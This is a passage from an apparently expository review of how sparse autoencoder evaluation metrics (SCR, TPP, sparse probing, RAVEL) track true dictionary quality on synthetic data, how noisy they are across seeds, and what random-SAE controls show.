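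The lower correlation with 16 latents is probably due to saturation. Almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features at that setting, even though their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The two dictionaries for the 100 images show the same problem, since a probe for "animal" distinguishes them with one latent but not with two.

TPP had no relationship with the direction score at 10 latents, which Chanin treats as TPP's standard setting. The correlation was 0.42 for features that the SAEs should not have learned, where TPP should not have tracked quality.

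SCR did better at 10 latents, but the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A measure that correlates positively with quality among imperfect SAEs won't necessarily give a perfect one the highest score. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores.

One possible reason is that SCR deletes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary keeps a single-feature concept in one latent, so deleting 10 latents also removes nine others, some of which may matter for the classification. Deleting 500 latents would make this problem much worse. In a worse dictionary, the concept may be spread over several latents, so fewer of the deleted latents are unrelated to it. If this explanation is right, a dictionary can score higher on SCR partly because it spreads each concept over about as many latents as the researcher deletes.

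The SCR results also changed with the synthetic data. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation at 10 latents was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values mean little. But the range makes it hard to rely on SCR with a real network, whose feature statistics are unknown.

### Noise and progress during training

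A measure can track true quality on average but be too noisy to compare two SAEs. To estimate the noise, Chanin scored the same Gemma SAE five times, changing only the measure's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. (The factor would be 2.77 if s were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate.)

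| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Standard sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

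For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so a single run is almost no help in telling which of two similar SAEs is better. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, from the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, is much less noisy than SAEBench's original five-dataset version. It also chooses each probe's regularisation by cross-validation, which makes the result less sensitive to how the probe is trained.

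These thresholds also apply to the random controls. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent is slightly smaller than the 0.035 needed to compare single runs. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three seeds, but the difference still wasn't significant. They scored interpretability once for each SAE, using 200 latents. Chanin's repeated scores for 200 latents had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.03 is near the limit of what can be detected from one run.

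Chanin then followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. The explanation score, RAVEL and both versions of sparse probing improved. TPP and SCR declined for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were deleted. With 10 deleted, TPP improved for all four, but SCR still declined for the two BatchTopK SAEs.

A decline could be correct if the SAEs were losing general latents to absorption. But the synthetic test gives an independent reason to doubt SCR and TPP. A measure that rises or falls depending on how many latents the researcher deletes is also hard to interpret. Chanin recommends not using either metric to evaluate SAEs. This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five SAEBench metrics on which they did best.

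All the measures were worse at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin's four similar variants were Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. For standard sparse probing with one latent, only 5% of the variation in scores came from the choice of variant, and 71% came from the random starting point of training. Apart from reconstruction metrics, only RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one or five latents clearly distinguished the variants.

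Even on these reliable metrics, the same variant did not always score best. Using one nested dictionary per step consistently scored better on the reconstruction metrics, while using two consistently scored better on the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with five latents. Repeating the measurements can't settle which is better, because the metrics define quality differently. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones. The measures that Chiaburu and colleagues computed for vision SAEs also mostly did not agree.

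### Ranking SAEs and judging them

Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse probing barely separates trained SAEs from partly random ones, whereas Chanin found that it ranks SAEs fairly well. Both can be true, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Suppose three trained SAEs have true quality scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and probing accuracies of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The rank correlation is perfect, but a partly random SAE could have an accuracy of 0.69.

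Some of the apparent conflict also comes from the choice of control. The main result for sparse probing used the frozen decoder, but Chanin's test with a shuffled decoder shows that sparse probing does not use the decoder at all. Freezing the decoder affects what the encoder learns, but the encoder can still learn to detect when concepts are present. The frozen encoder is therefore a more suitable control for this measure.

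With that control, the two studies agree closely. Using five latents, Korznikov and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.73 for the frozen encoder and 0.85 for the trained SAE. Chanin reports 0.74 for a fully random SAE and 0.86 for a trained one. Both studies used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but with different SAEs and somewhat different datasets. Sparse probing can therefore detect that an encoder has learned something, but a random encoder achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing (0.50). The random encoder probably benefits from the size of the dictionary, as untrained SAEs do in matching tests.

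An accuracy of 0.86 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Dividing the improvement over the random SAE by the largest possible improvement better measures what training achieved. For Chanin's SAE this is (0.858 − 0.744)/(1 − 0.744), or about 45%. If the random control had scored 0.60, the same accuracy would give about 65%.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Sparse probing can show which of two quite different designs is better without a random control, given enough datasets and training seeds. Citing a high score as evidence that an SAE has found a network's concepts requires the control. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their controls alongside any new design, on the same data and with several seeds where possible. They also recommend judging each measure separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. This makes sense because the controls test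 different parts of the SAE, and each measure depends on different parts.

### From synthetic features to real networks

All the evidence about true quality comes from synthetic activations. Chanin acknowledges that even a measure that passes his checks may be wrong on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. The synthetic data also assume that features are linear directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, their correlations and their hierarchy without knowing realistic values.

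They argue that the benchmark is realistic enough because it reproduces several results from language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs find concepts better than their reconstruction would suggest, matching pursuit SAEs find them worse than their reconstruction would suggest, and supervised probes beat SAEs. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also perform about equally well, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision.

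This agreement is encouraging, but using it to support the audit is partly circular. Some of the language model results, including the success of Matryoshka SAEs, come from SAEBench, whose measures Chanin then judges using the synthetic benchmark. If SCR and TPP are unreliable, the agreement rests on fewer measures than it first seemed. The synthetic benchmark also suits the nested training of Matryoshka SAEs, because most of its features form hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the hierarchy deeper and varied the correlations and frequencies, but this doesn't show that real networks have a similar structure.

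In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK recovered far more features than the other designs. This advantage may not have carried over to Gemma, where TopK's partly frozen versions were about as competitive with the trained SAE as those of other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. However, they judged the Gemma SAEs by measures they consider insufficient to establish real learning, so TopK might have found better features on Gemma too without the measures showing it.

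Failures on synthetic data are stronger evidence than successes, for measures as well as for SAEs. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than many flawed ones under simple, known conditions, so researchers would need a specific reason to trust SCR on a language model. Sparse probing's success on synthetic data only removes one reason to doubt it. Results on real SAEs also favor sparse probing, since its scores improved during training and SCR scores often did not, but those tests can't show whether either score tracks the true features.

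An intermediate test could use networks trained on board games, for which reliable labels exist. Researchers could rank the chess SAEs by sparse probing on some squares and check whether the same SAEs best reconstruct the rest of the board. This would test the measure on activations shaped by real training, although the network might still represent the board through features that nobody has labelled.
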